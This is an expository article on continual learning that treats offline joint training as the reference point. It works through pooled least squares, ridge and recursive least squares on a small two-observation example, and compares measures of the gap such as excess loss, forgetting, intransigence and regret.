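# Offline joint training as the benchmark for sequential learning: how close a continual learner can come to the pooled-data solution

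## What is a sequential learner compared with?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models whose training data arrive in portions over time. In ordinary training, a developer collects one dataset, shuffles it and runs an optimiser over it until the model fits. A continual learner, or sequential learner, updates its parameters on one portion, then loses most or all access to that portion and moves on to the next. Researchers call each portion a task, even when all the portions come from the same source, and they test the final model on all the tasks.

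The standard comparison is with offline joint training, or joint training for short, in which a developer trains the same kind of model with access to all the data at once. Researchers measure in several ways how far the sequential learner falls short of the jointly trained model, and this shortfall is the performance lost by learning in sequence.

There are practical reasons to train without the old data. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), an early paper on adding new abilities to image classifiers, points out that the old data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to train on again. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose developers would like to add the large amount of data that has appeared since its release efficiently and without damaging what the model could already do. Theorists define the restriction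 exactly. In the two-task setting of *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023), the learner may compute anything from the first dataset, but must then delete everything except a list of d numbers, where d is the number of parameters, which leaves only enough room for one copy of the model.

If the learner simply trains on each new task as it comes, its parameters change to fit the new data and its performance on the old tasks collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The joint model helps to diagnose the cause. The same network can learn both tasks when it trains on old and new examples in alternation (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*), so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity in the network.

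Problems also differ in what the model must do at test time, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each test input belongs to, so even training a separate network for each task would be a legitimate solution. In domain-incremental learning, the model does the same task on new kinds of input, as when a driving system has to cope with new weather without being told what the weather is. In class-incremental learning, the number of possible classes grows. A classifier that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must tell a cat from a cow although it never trained on the two together. The reference model depends on the scenario. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) compares task-incremental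 learners with a multitask model that learns all the tasks simultaneously, and class-incremental learners with a single classifier trained on all the classes together.

### The joint solution in linear regression

Linear regression is the setting in which one can write the joint solution down exactly. Each observation consists of a vector x of d features and a number y, and the model predicts y by the product xᵀw, where w is the vector of parameters. Pooled least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error over all observations from all tasks:

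minimise Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives a system of linear equations, the normal equations:

G w = b, where G = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ yᵢxᵢ

The d-by-d Gram matrix G measures how much information the data carry about each direction of the parameters. For a unit vector u, uᵀGu is the sum of the squares (xᵢᵀu)². If that sum is zero, moving w along u changes none of the predictions, so the data do not determine w in that direction. If the sum is positive for every unit vector u, G is invertible and the pooled solution is unique, given by w = G⁻¹b.

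Two observations are enough for a worked example, with each one serving as a task. Observation 1 is x = (1, 0), y = 1. Observation 2 is x = (1, 1), y = 3. The first contributes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the Gram matrix, the second a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). On the other side, b = 1·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (4, 3). The normal equations are

2w₁ + w₂ = 4
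w₁ + w₂ = 3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₁ = 1, and then w₂ = 2. The joint solution w = (1, 2) fits both observations exactly.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, call this pooled fit the oracle estimator because a real continual learner could not compute it from the raw data. They assume that all the tasks share one true parameter vector and that every label has independent noise of variance σ². The expected squared distance between the pooled estimate and the true vector is then σ² divided by each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, summed over the eigenvector directions. More tasks can only enlarge the eigenvalues, so the benchmark keeps improving as data come in. In the two-observation example the sum is 3σ². About 2.6σ² of it lies along roughly (1, −1.6), a direction about which the two observations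 carry little information.

The pooled-data solution depends on how the tasks are weighted. Zhao and colleagues sum errors over observations, so a task with ten times the data counts ten times as much. The thesis *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) averages the loss within each task before summing, so every task counts equally. The two objectives generally have different minimisers when the tasks differ in size and no single w fits all the data.

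Ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of the parameter vector:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²

Its normal equations are (G + λI)w = b, where I is the identity matrix. For any positive λ they have exactly one solution, even if G has no inverse. With λ = 1 the example becomes

3w₁ + w₂ = 4
w₁ + 2w₂ = 3

and the solution is w = (1, 1). This vector predicts 1 and 2 where the labels are 1 and 3, so its squared error is 1; with a penalty of 2 its total is 3. The least-squares vector (1, 2) has no error but a penalty of 5. Both vectors are joint solutions, each to its own problem, and a sequential ridge learner that ends at (1, 1) has lost nothing relative to joint ridge with the same λ.

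The remaining case is the overparameterized model, which has more parameters than observations, as modern neural networks often do. Many parameter vectors fit the data perfectly, so defining "the" joint solution requires a rule for choosing among them. The usual choice is the shortest vector, called the minimum-norm solution. If X is the matrix with one observation per row, and the rows are linearly independent, this solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. For example, any vector (1, w₂) fits observation 1 on its own, and the shortest is (1, 0). Ridge regression on the same observation gives (1/(1 + λ), 0), which approaches (1, 0) as λ approaches zero. Li, Wu and Braverman define their joint solution as the minimum-norm solution for both datasets together. Peng and Vidal treat the minimum-norm solution for all tasks as the true model that a sequential learner tries to recover.

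### Why joint training became the upper bound

Li and colleagues write that joint learning can serve as an imaginary upper baseline because it uses strictly more information than any continual method. Someone with all the data could feed it to the model one task at a time and do exactly what the sequential learner would have done, so the best procedure with full access to the data is at least as good as the best procedure without it.

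In an experiment, "joint training" means one architecture, one optimiser, one learning-rate schedule and one starting point, and the argument above does not guarantee that this combination makes good use of the extra data. Pooled least squares minimises the squared error on the pooled data by definition, so no sequential learner with the same linear model can achieve a lower error on those data. But it can do worse than a sequential learner on fresh data. Suppose the true vector in the running example were (1, 1) and noise had raised the second label from 2 to 3. Pooled least squares would still return (1, 2), and a learner that happened to stop at (1, 1) would be nearer the truth.

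In deep networks even the narrow guarantee no longer holds, because an optimiser may not find the lowest training loss. Li and Hoiem encountered this in 2016. Their method trains only on the new task's images while holding the network's old outputs on those images roughly constant, and they described joint training as an upper bound on its performance. In one test they taught AlexNet, an image network already trained on the ImageNet photographs, to recognise bird species. Their method reached 57.7% on the birds and joint training 56.6%, while on ImageNet joint training was ahead, 55.3% to 54.7%. Across seven such pairs of tasks, joint training was always ahead on the old task but clearly ahead on the new one only once. The margins on the new tasks were mostly below one percentage point, on averages of three runs. With the larger network VGG, joint training was ahead on both tasks, by 2.5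 points on the birds and 8 on ImageNet. Joint training therefore fell slightly short as an upper bound, and only with the weaker network. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that it may fall further short where tasks change sharply.

The upper bound set by joint training can also be lower than what separate models would achieve. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* describes joint training as the best compromise between the tasks within the model's capacity. In Li and Hoiem's experiments, an AlexNet trained jointly on bird species and a large collection of scene photographs scored about 1.5 points lower on the scenes than the original network. They attribute the drop to a lack of shared parameters that suit both tasks.

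### Three reference models called "joint"

In the strict sense, joint training trains a fresh model once on all the data. *Avalanche* (2021), a software library for continual-learning experiments, implements it this way by joining the whole stream into a single dataset. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, call it offline joint training and distinguish it from incremental joint training, in which the existing model continues to train at each stage on all the data received so far. The incremental model need not forget, because it can train on all the earlier data, but networks that have trained for a long time can become worse at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note that continuing to train on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, and that practitioners in industry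 therefore tend to retrain from scratch at intervals despite the expense.

The distinction makes no difference in the linear example, because the pooled problem has one solution and training that converges will end at (1, 2) from any starting point. It matters when many solutions fit the data. Gradient descent on observation 1 alone ends at (1, 0) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (1, 5) if it starts from (0, 5), because training on that observation never changes the second parameter. A deep network has many directions in which its parameters can change without affecting the fit, so the starting point can determine which of the fitting models training reaches.

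The literature does not use the terms "joint" and "cumulative" training consistently. *Characterizing Continual Learning Scenarios and Strategies for Audio Analysis* (2024) distinguishes joint training, which is done once, from "cumulative" training, which restarts from scratch on all the data so far whenever a new portion arrives. It treats both as upper bounds. After the last portion, the two amount to the same procedure. The thesis *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) uses the single label "Cumulative/Joint" for training on everything up to the current task.

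Some joint runs start from an already trained model, and the pooled data may then leave out the data used to train that model. In *ContinualDrive*, a study of planning software for self-driving cars, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to a deployed planner by dividing existing driving logs into seven groups. They started their joint runs from two trained planners, one of their own and one with officially published weights, and continued training on the shuffled union of the groups. This recovered much of the driving performance that sequential updates had lost, but the resulting planners did not beat the original ones in simulated driving. They call these runs joint references rather than upper bounds, which is sensible because the original planners did at least as well.

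The most important ambiguity in "joint training" is how much of the model is trained. Many recent methods train only a linear last layer on frozen features, the outputs of a pretrained network whose weights no longer change. Fitting that layer to all the data is the ridge problem from above, with the network's outputs in place of x and class indicators in place of y. *SPARCL* (2026) writes its objective in this form. *ACIL* (2022) calls the least-squares version "joint learning", and *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) uses the term "joint ridge oracle". Momeni and Liu instead use "Joint" to mean fine-tuning the entire pretrained network on all the classes.

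A method can match the last-layer reference and still fall short of the full one. Momeni and Liu's survey includes linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that needs only the average feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A learner can accumulate both task by task, so on frozen features the order of the data doesn't affect the result. On CLINC, a dataset of 150 kinds of user request, linear discriminant analysis reached 93.7%, while fine-tuning the whole network on all the classes reached 95.3%. On a dataset of 77 kinds of banking query, the figures were 89.1% and 91.4%. These differences of about two points come from the choice of classifier and from keeping the features fixed, so a joint fit of the same classifier on the same features would have them too.

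## How is the gap to joint training measured?

Once researchers have chosen a reference model, they can compare a sequential learner with it by parameters, training loss, loss on new data or accuracy. A learner can be close to the jointly trained model by one measure and far from it by another.

### Distance and excess loss

The simplest measure is the distance between the continual learner's parameters and the jointly trained ones, ‖w − w_joint‖. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) squares this distance and divides it by ‖w_joint‖², so a learner with all its parameters at zero scores 1. Where many parameter vectors fit the data equally well, the paper uses the one with the smallest norm as w_joint.

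The gap to joint training in the usual sense is a difference in loss. It is the sequential learner's excess loss on the pooled data:

L(w) − L(w_joint), where L(w) = Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)²

For squared loss, one can calculate this gap from the parameters and the Gram matrix G alone. Let e = w − w_joint be the error in the parameters, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀw_joint be what the joint solution leaves unexplained in observation i. Then

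L(w) = Σ (rᵢ − xᵢᵀe)² = Σ rᵢ² − 2eᵀ(Σ xᵢrᵢ) + eᵀGe

The first term is L(w_joint). The second is zero, because the normal equations are equivalent to Σ xᵢrᵢ = 0. That leaves

L(w) − L(w_joint) = (w − w_joint)ᵀ G (w − w_joint)

In the running example, suppose a learner starts at (0, 0), fits observation 1 and reaches (1, 0). To fit observation 2 it needs w₁ + w₂ = 3, and the shortest move to satisfy this ends at (2, 1). The joint solution is (1, 2), so e = (1, −1) and the formula gives an excess loss of 1. Computing the loss directly gives the same result, because the learner now predicts 2 for observation 1, whose label is 1, and predicts observation 2 exactly.

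The vector (2, 3) is just as far from (1, 2), but its excess loss is 5 because its error lies along (1, 1), a direction the data constrain much more tightly. In general, an error of length s along an eigenvector of G adds s² times the eigenvalue to the loss. The eigenvalues here are about 2.6 and 0.38, so an error in the most constrained direction adds almost seven times as much loss as an equally long error in the least constrained direction.

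A learner's parameters can be far from the joint solution even when its loss is only slightly higher. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses a learner that alternates between two tasks and fits each one exactly every time. Suppose each task is a single observation, with feature vectors of length 1 that point one degree apart. By the paper's formulas, the squared distance to the joint solution can still be 97% of its starting value after 100 fits. If the joint solution has length 1, the average squared error at that point is only about 0.00015, because the two observations are nearly identical and hardly constrain the direction in which the learner is wrong. Evron and colleagues conclude that a guarantee on the loss can hold for all datasets, but a guarantee on the distance cannot.

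Loss is the more relevant measure for a model that will keep predicting the same kind of data. The distance between its parameters and the joint solution matters if later data vary in directions where the earlier data varied little, because errors that barely affected the loss before will then show up in the predictions.

### New data and accuracy

Excess loss on the pooled data is a statement about training examples. The corresponding quantity for new data is the excess risk, R(w) − R(w_joint), where R(w) is the expected squared error on a fresh observation. If the labels follow a true vector w* plus independent noise of variance σ², then

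R(w) = σ² + (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over new observations. The errors now count from the true vector, and the joint solution has an error of its own, so the excess risk can be negative. In the earlier example with a noisy second label, the learner that stopped at the true vector (1, 1) has an excess loss of 1 on the pooled data. On new observations that share the two old feature vectors in equal numbers, its excess risk is −0.5.

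Theorists have mostly used training loss. Tsipory and colleagues chose it to separate the effects of learning in sequence from the problem of generalising to new examples. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, instead measure forgetting on new examples from the old tasks, and point out that memorising the old training set is then not enough to do well. A learner could fit a stored sample of old data perfectly and still have become worse at the task.

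Experimenters usually report accuracy on held-out test data. *ProDER* (2025), a study of fault prediction in electricity grids, defines the gap as

gap = ACC_joint − ACC_CL

where ACC_CL is the continual learner's accuracy on the whole test set after the last task. Other scores can take the place of accuracy. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) uses F1, which penalises both missed and false detections, computed pixel by pixel. Plain sequential fine-tuning ended 0.11 below joint training, and two versions of a continual method ended 0.02 and 0.01 below it.

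Accuracy measures only whether the correct class has the highest score. A classifier can lose most of its margin on an old class with no change in accuracy, and then its accuracy on that class can drop suddenly. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) tracked this epoch by epoch in an image classifier that replayed 2,000 stored examples. Accuracy on individual classes sometimes jumped by more than 0.35 at the boundary between tasks, while continuous measures declined gradually. Classes with the same accuracy also differed considerably on the continuous measures, and accuracy gave no further information once it reached zero. Two learners with the same accuracy gap can therefore have quite different gaps in loss.

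### Scores relative to offline accuracy

A gap of ten points means something different when joint training reaches 95% than when it reaches 40%. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, dealt with this by dividing by the accuracy of a network trained offline. Their overall score averages the ratio over all stages of learning after the first:

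Ω_all = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (α_all,t / α_ideal), with t running from 2 to T

Here T is the number of training sessions, α_all,t is the accuracy after session t on all classes seen so far, and α_ideal is the offline accuracy on the first session's data. A second score, Ω_base, is computed the same way from accuracy on the first session's data alone. A third, Ω_new, is the average accuracy on each new session immediately after learning it, and is not divided by α_ideal.

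Kemker and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. In one experiment, the network first learned half the classes and then the rest one by one. On the bird data, an ordinary network learned every new class perfectly (Ω_new of 1.000) but lost nearly everything else (Ω_all of 0.031). GeppNet, which stores and replays all its training data, reached an Ω_all of 0.585 on the birds and 0.922 on the digits.

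In another experiment, each session used the same data with the input features shuffled differently. On the digits, GeppNet retained the first session well (Ω_base = 0.912) but learned little afterwards (Ω_new = 0.242), and its Ω_all was 0.364.

Ω_all does not quite measure the gap to joint training, because its divisor stays fixed while the problem grows. Suppose offline training reaches 80% on the first 100 classes and 60% on all 200. A learner that matched it exactly at the end would score 0.75 (60/80) for that stage, although its gap is zero. The ratio is also unreliable when the reference is very weak. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) reports this problem with convolutional networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The baseline there was at chance level, so small fluctuations above it were enough to produce a misleadingly good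 score.

### Forgetting and the shortfall at learning

GeppNet's results on the shuffled digits show that a learner can fall behind without forgetting much. One can separate the two causes exactly. Let wᵢ be the parameters just after the learner has trained on task i, w_T its final parameters, and Lᵢ the loss on task i. Adding and subtracting Lᵢ(wᵢ) gives

Lᵢ(w_T) − Lᵢ(w_joint) = [Lᵢ(w_T) − Lᵢ(wᵢ)] + [Lᵢ(wᵢ) − Lᵢ(w_joint)]

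The first bracket is forgetting, the rise in loss on the task since the learner finished training on it. The second is the shortfall at learning, which is how much higher the learner's loss on the task was than the joint solution's when that training ended. Summing the left-hand side over all tasks gives the gap on the pooled data.

A learner that forgets nothing can still have a larger gap than one that forgets. The learner that ended at (2, 1) fitted each observation perfectly when it arrived, so its whole gap of 1 is forgetting of observation 1. Another learner that reaches (1, 0) after observation 1 and then stops updating forgets nothing, but it predicts 1 for observation 2, whose label is 3. Its gap is 4, all of it shortfall.

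A zero gap does not mean zero forgetting either. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which is also its prediction, and the labels are 0 in task 1 and 2 in task 2. The joint solution is w = 1, with a squared error of 1 on each task. A learner that moves from w = 0 after task 1 to w = 1 after task 2 matches the joint solution, but its loss on task 1 has risen from 0 to 1. This forgetting of 1 cancels the learner's shortfall of −1 right after task 1, when its loss on that task was 1 lower than the joint solution's. When tasks conflict, a good joint fit requires some forgetting.

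This cannot happen if the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that one parameter vector fits all of them with zero error. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption partly to rule out cases where forgetting is beneficial. Under this assumption, a learner that fits each task perfectly when it arrives has no shortfall, so its forgetting equals its excess loss. Many theoretical papers therefore use "forgetting" for the average loss on earlier tasks. With noisy or conflicting data, forgetting and excess loss differ.

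Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced a measure of the shortfall for classifiers under the name intransigence:

Iₖ = a*ₖ − aₖ,ₖ

Here aₖ,ₖ is the learner's accuracy on task k just after training on it, and a*ₖ is the accuracy on the same task of a reference model trained on all the data from tasks 1 to k. They measure forgetting from the learner's best accuracy on a task. If accuracy on task 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6 and finally 0.5, they count 0.3 of forgetting, whereas measuring from the initial 0.7 would give 0.2. Because of this, and because their reference model changes with k, their two measures do not add up exactly to the final accuracy gap. The definitions in *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) come closer. Its learning accuracy is the average accuracy on each task directly after training on it, and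 the gap between joint accuracy and average final accuracy is exactly the sum of joint accuracy minus learning accuracy and learning accuracy minus average final accuracy.

Chaudhry and colleagues split the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The results below are from tests after the last task, with the network choosing among all ten digits.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
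|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Path integral | 57.6% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Path integral with stored examples | 78.7% | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Elastic weight consolidation and path integral both penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They nearly eliminated forgetting but hardly learned the last pair of digits. Storing ten examples of each earlier digit more than doubled the path integral method's forgetting but raised its accuracy by 21 points, so ranking by forgetting alone would have favoured the less accurate version.

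Intransigence can mislead in the other direction, by making a poor model look good. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with no protection against forgetting beyond a few stored examples had an intransigence of −0.3. This means its accuracy on the newest classes was 30 percentage points higher than the reference model's, but its average accuracy over all classes was 12.9%.

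Forgetting has other defects when used as the only score. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) compares a hypothetical model whose accuracy on the first task drops from 100% to 80% with one whose accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. The second forgets fewer points only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that guesses at random, so its accuracy falls from 50% with two classes to 10% with ten. The usual formula counts this as 40 points of forgetting, even though the classifier never learned anything.

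In class-incremental problems, part of what looks like forgetting is the task getting harder, because accuracy just after learning is measured on an easier test than accuracy at the end. This affects the split but not the total gap, since the sequential and joint models are tested on the same ten classes at the end.

The total gap does not indicate its cause. *ProDER* describes its accuracy gap as a measure of forgetting, but a failure to learn the later tasks would widen it just as much. It is better to report the gap and the average forgetting together, as the study of medical images recommends.

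### Regret

Online learning, a neighbouring field, scores a learner on predictions made along the way. In each round the learner predicts, sees the correct answer and updates. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, give the standard definition of regret, which compares the total loss of these predictions with that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ₋₁) − min over w of Σ ℓₜ(w)

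Here ℓₜ is the loss in round t, and wₜ₋₁ are the learner's parameters before it trains on that round's data. The second sum is the loss of the joint solution, so regret and the gap both compare the learner with that solution. The gap uses the loss of the final parameters on all the data, while regret uses the loss of each earlier set of parameters on the next round's data.

A learner with full access to past data can therefore have a zero gap and considerable regret. Suppose it refits ridge regression with λ = 1 to all the data seen so far after each observation. Its weights start at (0, 0), so it predicts 0 for observation 1. The label is 1, so the loss is 1. Refitting changes the weights to (0.5, 0), so it predicts 0.5 for observation 2. The label is 3, so the loss is 6.25. The last refit gives (1, 1), which is the joint ridge solution, so the gap on the ridge objective is zero. Its regret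 against (1, 2), which fits both observations perfectly, is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25.

The next table shows these measures for four learners that all start at (0, 0). The gap is in squared error without the ridge penalty, and the least-squares refit uses the minimum-norm solution.

| Learner | Final w | Squared distance to (1, 2) | Gap on the pooled data | Forgetting of observation 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
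| Moves as little as possible to fit each observation | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stops learning after observation 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Refits least squares to all data so far | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Refits ridge to all data so far | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 7.25 |

Three of the learners have the same regret because all three are at (1, 0) when observation 2 arrives. Their gaps differ only because of what they do next, which regret does not measure. The ridge learner has negative forgetting because the second observation improved its fit to the first.

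Over long sequences, forgetting can be small while regret is large, or the other way round, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues illustrate with two cases. If the tasks are orthogonal, each update leaves the earlier fits untouched and forgetting is zero, but nothing learned so far helps with the next task, so regret is large. In the second case, each task closely resembles the one before it, but the tasks gradually drift away from the first. The learner is then almost right about each new task, so its average regret tends to zero. By the end, however, it has moved so far that its forgetting approaches the maximum.

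Most results on linear regression in online learning theory concern learners that keep all the relevant information from past data. Repeated ridge refitting, which solves a joint problem before every prediction, is called the "incremental off-line algorithm" in *Relative Loss Bounds for On-line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family* (2013). Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem*, prove that a variant of this algorithm has a regret of about dB² ln T over T rounds, where d is the number of parameters and B limits the size of the labels. The bound holds for any sequence of features and bounded labels, with no assumption about noise. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) proves a guarantee for ridge predictions clipped to the known range of the labels.

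A regret of this size shrinks towards zero when averaged over rounds, but the total keeps growing even though the learner keeps all past information. Regret therefore includes the extra loss from not knowing future data, which more memory cannot remove. The gap to joint training measures only the extra loss from no longer having access to past data.

### Forgetting and regret on general data

Proofs about continual learning usually assume that the examples within each task are drawn independently from one distribution. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*. Their learner keeps its current parameters and a d-by-d matrix that accumulates the Gram matrices of past tasks. It uses the matrix to penalise parameter changes in directions that the old data had determined.

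In the first setting, one true vector w* generates all the tasks. The features must be bounded, and the noise must average zero given everything that came before. Linear regression, logistic regression and regression with outputs cut off at fixed limits all fit this setting.

They define forgetting Fₜ as the current model's average loss over the t tasks seen so far, and regret Rₜ as the average loss on each task just before learning it. Neither definition subtracts a reference, so one has to compare both with L*ₜ, the average loss of the true vector. With probability one,

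Fₜ = L*ₜ + O(√(log t / t))
Rₜ = L*ₜ + O(log t / t)

where O(·) stands for a term no larger than a constant times the expression in brackets. After 10,000 tasks the two expressions are about 0.03 and 0.0009. Multiplied by t, the excess in the second line grows like log t, the same rate as in the bounds for online ridge regression.

Convergence of the parameters requires the data to vary in every direction, although neither result does. The squared distance to w* is at most of order log t divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated Gram matrix, so this eigenvalue has to grow faster than log t. The quadratic formula for excess loss explains the difference, because parameter errors in directions where the data never vary can persist forever without affecting the loss.

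The slower rate for forgetting is an upper bound for a broad class of models, so it isn't evidence that continual learners are worse at remembering than at predicting. In linear regression, a short argument gives a tighter bound. Zhu and colleagues' update there gives the same parameters as a ridge refit on all the data, as long as the step that keeps the parameters within a fixed radius never takes effect. The refit minimises the pooled loss plus a penalty, so its pooled loss can exceed that of w* by at most the penalty on w*. That penalty is a constant, and the excess in Fₜ is at most a constant divided by t.

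Assumptions about the tasks can also give a faster rate. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) considers jointly realizable tasks that arrive in random order. For linear regression started at zero, it bounds the expected forgetting after k tasks by 10R²‖w*‖²/k, where w* fits every task and R is an upper bound on the size of the data matrices. Zhu and colleagues' result allows noise and does not require a random order.

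Their second setting, for linear regression only, gives each task its own true vector, scattered around a common centre w*. The deviations must have mean zero given the past, which rules out a steady drift. If the features are bounded, the rates are the same as before, with L*ₜ now the average loss at the centre. In a simulation with 100 tasks from three groups, plain gradient descent jumped to whichever group it had seen last, while their method settled near the centre. The excess loss over the best shared model therefore vanishes, but more tasks do not reduce the gap in loss between that shared model and separate models for each task.

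## When do sequential updates equal pooled least squares?

Zhu and colleagues' learner gives the same parameters as a ridge refit on all the data, without revisiting old observations. This works because, with squared loss, the normal equations of pooled ridge regression, (G + λI)w = b, depend on the data only through the Gram matrix G = Σ xxᵀ and the vector b = Σ yx. A learner that keeps these two sums can delete the observations and still compute the pooled estimate.

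### Sums in place of data

If task t contributes Gₜ and bₜ, the totals over T tasks are

G = G₁ + … + G_T and b = b₁ + … + b_T

A sum is the same however its terms are ordered or grouped, so neither the order of the tasks nor the way the data are split into tasks affects the estimate. Statisticians call these sums sufficient statistics because two datasets with the same sums give the same estimate.

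In the running example, the contributions of the two observations add up to the G and b of the joint problem, so with λ = 1 the learner obtains the joint ridge solution, (1, 1).

With one more number, Σ y², the learner can also compute the squared error of any parameter vector on data it has deleted:

L(w) = Σ y² − 2bᵀw + wᵀGw

At w = (1, 1) this is 10 − 14 + 5 = 1, which matches the error computed directly from the observations. A learner that keeps separate sums for each task can therefore measure its forgetting on old training data without storing it.

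A learner can also remove old data from the sums. Pollock's *Recursive Estimation and the Kalman Filter* describes rolling regression, which bases each estimate on the latest n observations. Each step adds the newest observation and subtracts the oldest, and the result equals a fresh fit to those n. To subtract an observation, the learner needs a copy of it.

### Recursive least squares

Solving the normal equations afresh after every observation takes a number of operations proportional to d³. Recursive least squares avoids this by keeping the current estimate w and the inverse matrix P = (λI + G)⁻¹, and updating both. It relies on the Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the new inverse after a matrix A gains a term xxᵀ. With P = A⁻¹,

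(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = P − P x xᵀP / (1 + xᵀPx)

Multiplying the right-hand side by A + xxᵀ confirms the formula, because the product is I + xxᵀP − (1 + s)xxᵀP/(1 + s) = I, where s is the number xᵀPx. The only division is by the number 1 + s, so the update takes about d² operations. StatLect's *Matrix inversion lemmas* gives the same comparison of d³ with d², and adds that the update has a higher constant of proportionality, so it saves computation only when the matrix is large enough.

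The new estimate follows from the new inverse. Let k = Px/(1 + s), a vector known as the gain. Multiplying the identity by x gives P_new x = k, and multiplying it by b gives P_new b = w − k xᵀw, since Pb is the old estimate w. The new estimate is P_new(b + yx), so

w_new = w + k (y − xᵀw)
P_new = P − k xᵀP

The learner predicts the new label, computes its error, and moves along k by an amount proportional to the error.

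The running example with λ = 1 starts at w = (0, 0) and P = I. After observation 1, w = (0.5, 0) and P = diag(0.5, 1), the diagonal matrix with those two entries. The update for observation 2, with x = (1, 1) and y = 3, goes as follows:

Px = (0.5, 1) and 1 + xᵀPx = 2.5
k = (0.5, 1)/2.5 = (0.2, 0.4)
y − xᵀw = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
w_new = (0.5, 0) + 2.5·(0.2, 0.4) = (1, 1)

This is the pooled ridge solution. The second parameter moves twice as far as the first because observation 1 already carried information about the first parameter. In the opposite order, the learner reaches (1, 1) after observation 2 alone. That estimate predicts observation 1 exactly, so it doesn't change. The final P is the same in both orders, with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6).

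For a task with n observations, the Woodbury identity does the whole update at once. If X holds the task's feature vectors as rows,

P_new = P − PXᵀ(I + XPXᵀ)⁻¹XP

The matrix to invert is n × n, so this saves work when n is much smaller than d. For larger tasks, adding XᵀX to the stored Gram matrix and solving the system once takes less computation.

Because P must have a starting value, recursive least squares always computes a ridge estimate, with λ set by that value. In the example, starting from P = 1000·I means λ = 0.001 and gives an estimate of about (1.001, 1.997), close to the least-squares solution (1, 2). In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried starting values of 10, 100 and 1000 on synthetic data, and the estimates soon approached ordinary least squares in each case.

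The method is much older than machine learning. Pollock traces it to a short passage in the papers on least squares that Gauss presented between 1821 and 1826, which works out how the estimates change when one more equation is added to the system. Hardly anyone noticed it for well over a century. Plackett rediscovered the algorithm in 1950, again with little effect. Kalman, working on control theory, derived a more general version in 1960, apparently without knowing of either, and his version led to a large literature.

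*What Is the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury Formula?* (2020) finds the general matrix identity in a 1944 paper by Duncan, several years before the publications that gave it its name. Hager's *Updating the Inverse of a Matrix* (1989) surveys its uses in fields from statistics to structural analysis. Around 1990, neural-network researchers applied recursive least squares layer by layer to speed up training. Peng and Vidal describe orthogonal weight modification, a later method for reducing forgetting, as an application of the same idea.

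### The update as a penalty and as Bayesian inference

The same update is also a penalised fit to the new observation. Let A = λI + G be the matrix for the old data and J(v) the old ridge objective, which has its minimum at the old estimate w. Since J is quadratic, the calculation behind the excess-loss formula gives

J(v) = J(w) + (v − w)ᵀA(v − w)

Adding the new squared error to both sides gives the pooled objective. The term J(w) is a constant, so the pooled estimate is the v that minimises

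(y − xᵀv)² + (v − w)ᵀA(v − w)

The second term penalises movement away from the old estimate, and A sets the price of each direction according to how much information the old data carried about it. For observation 2 in the example the expression is

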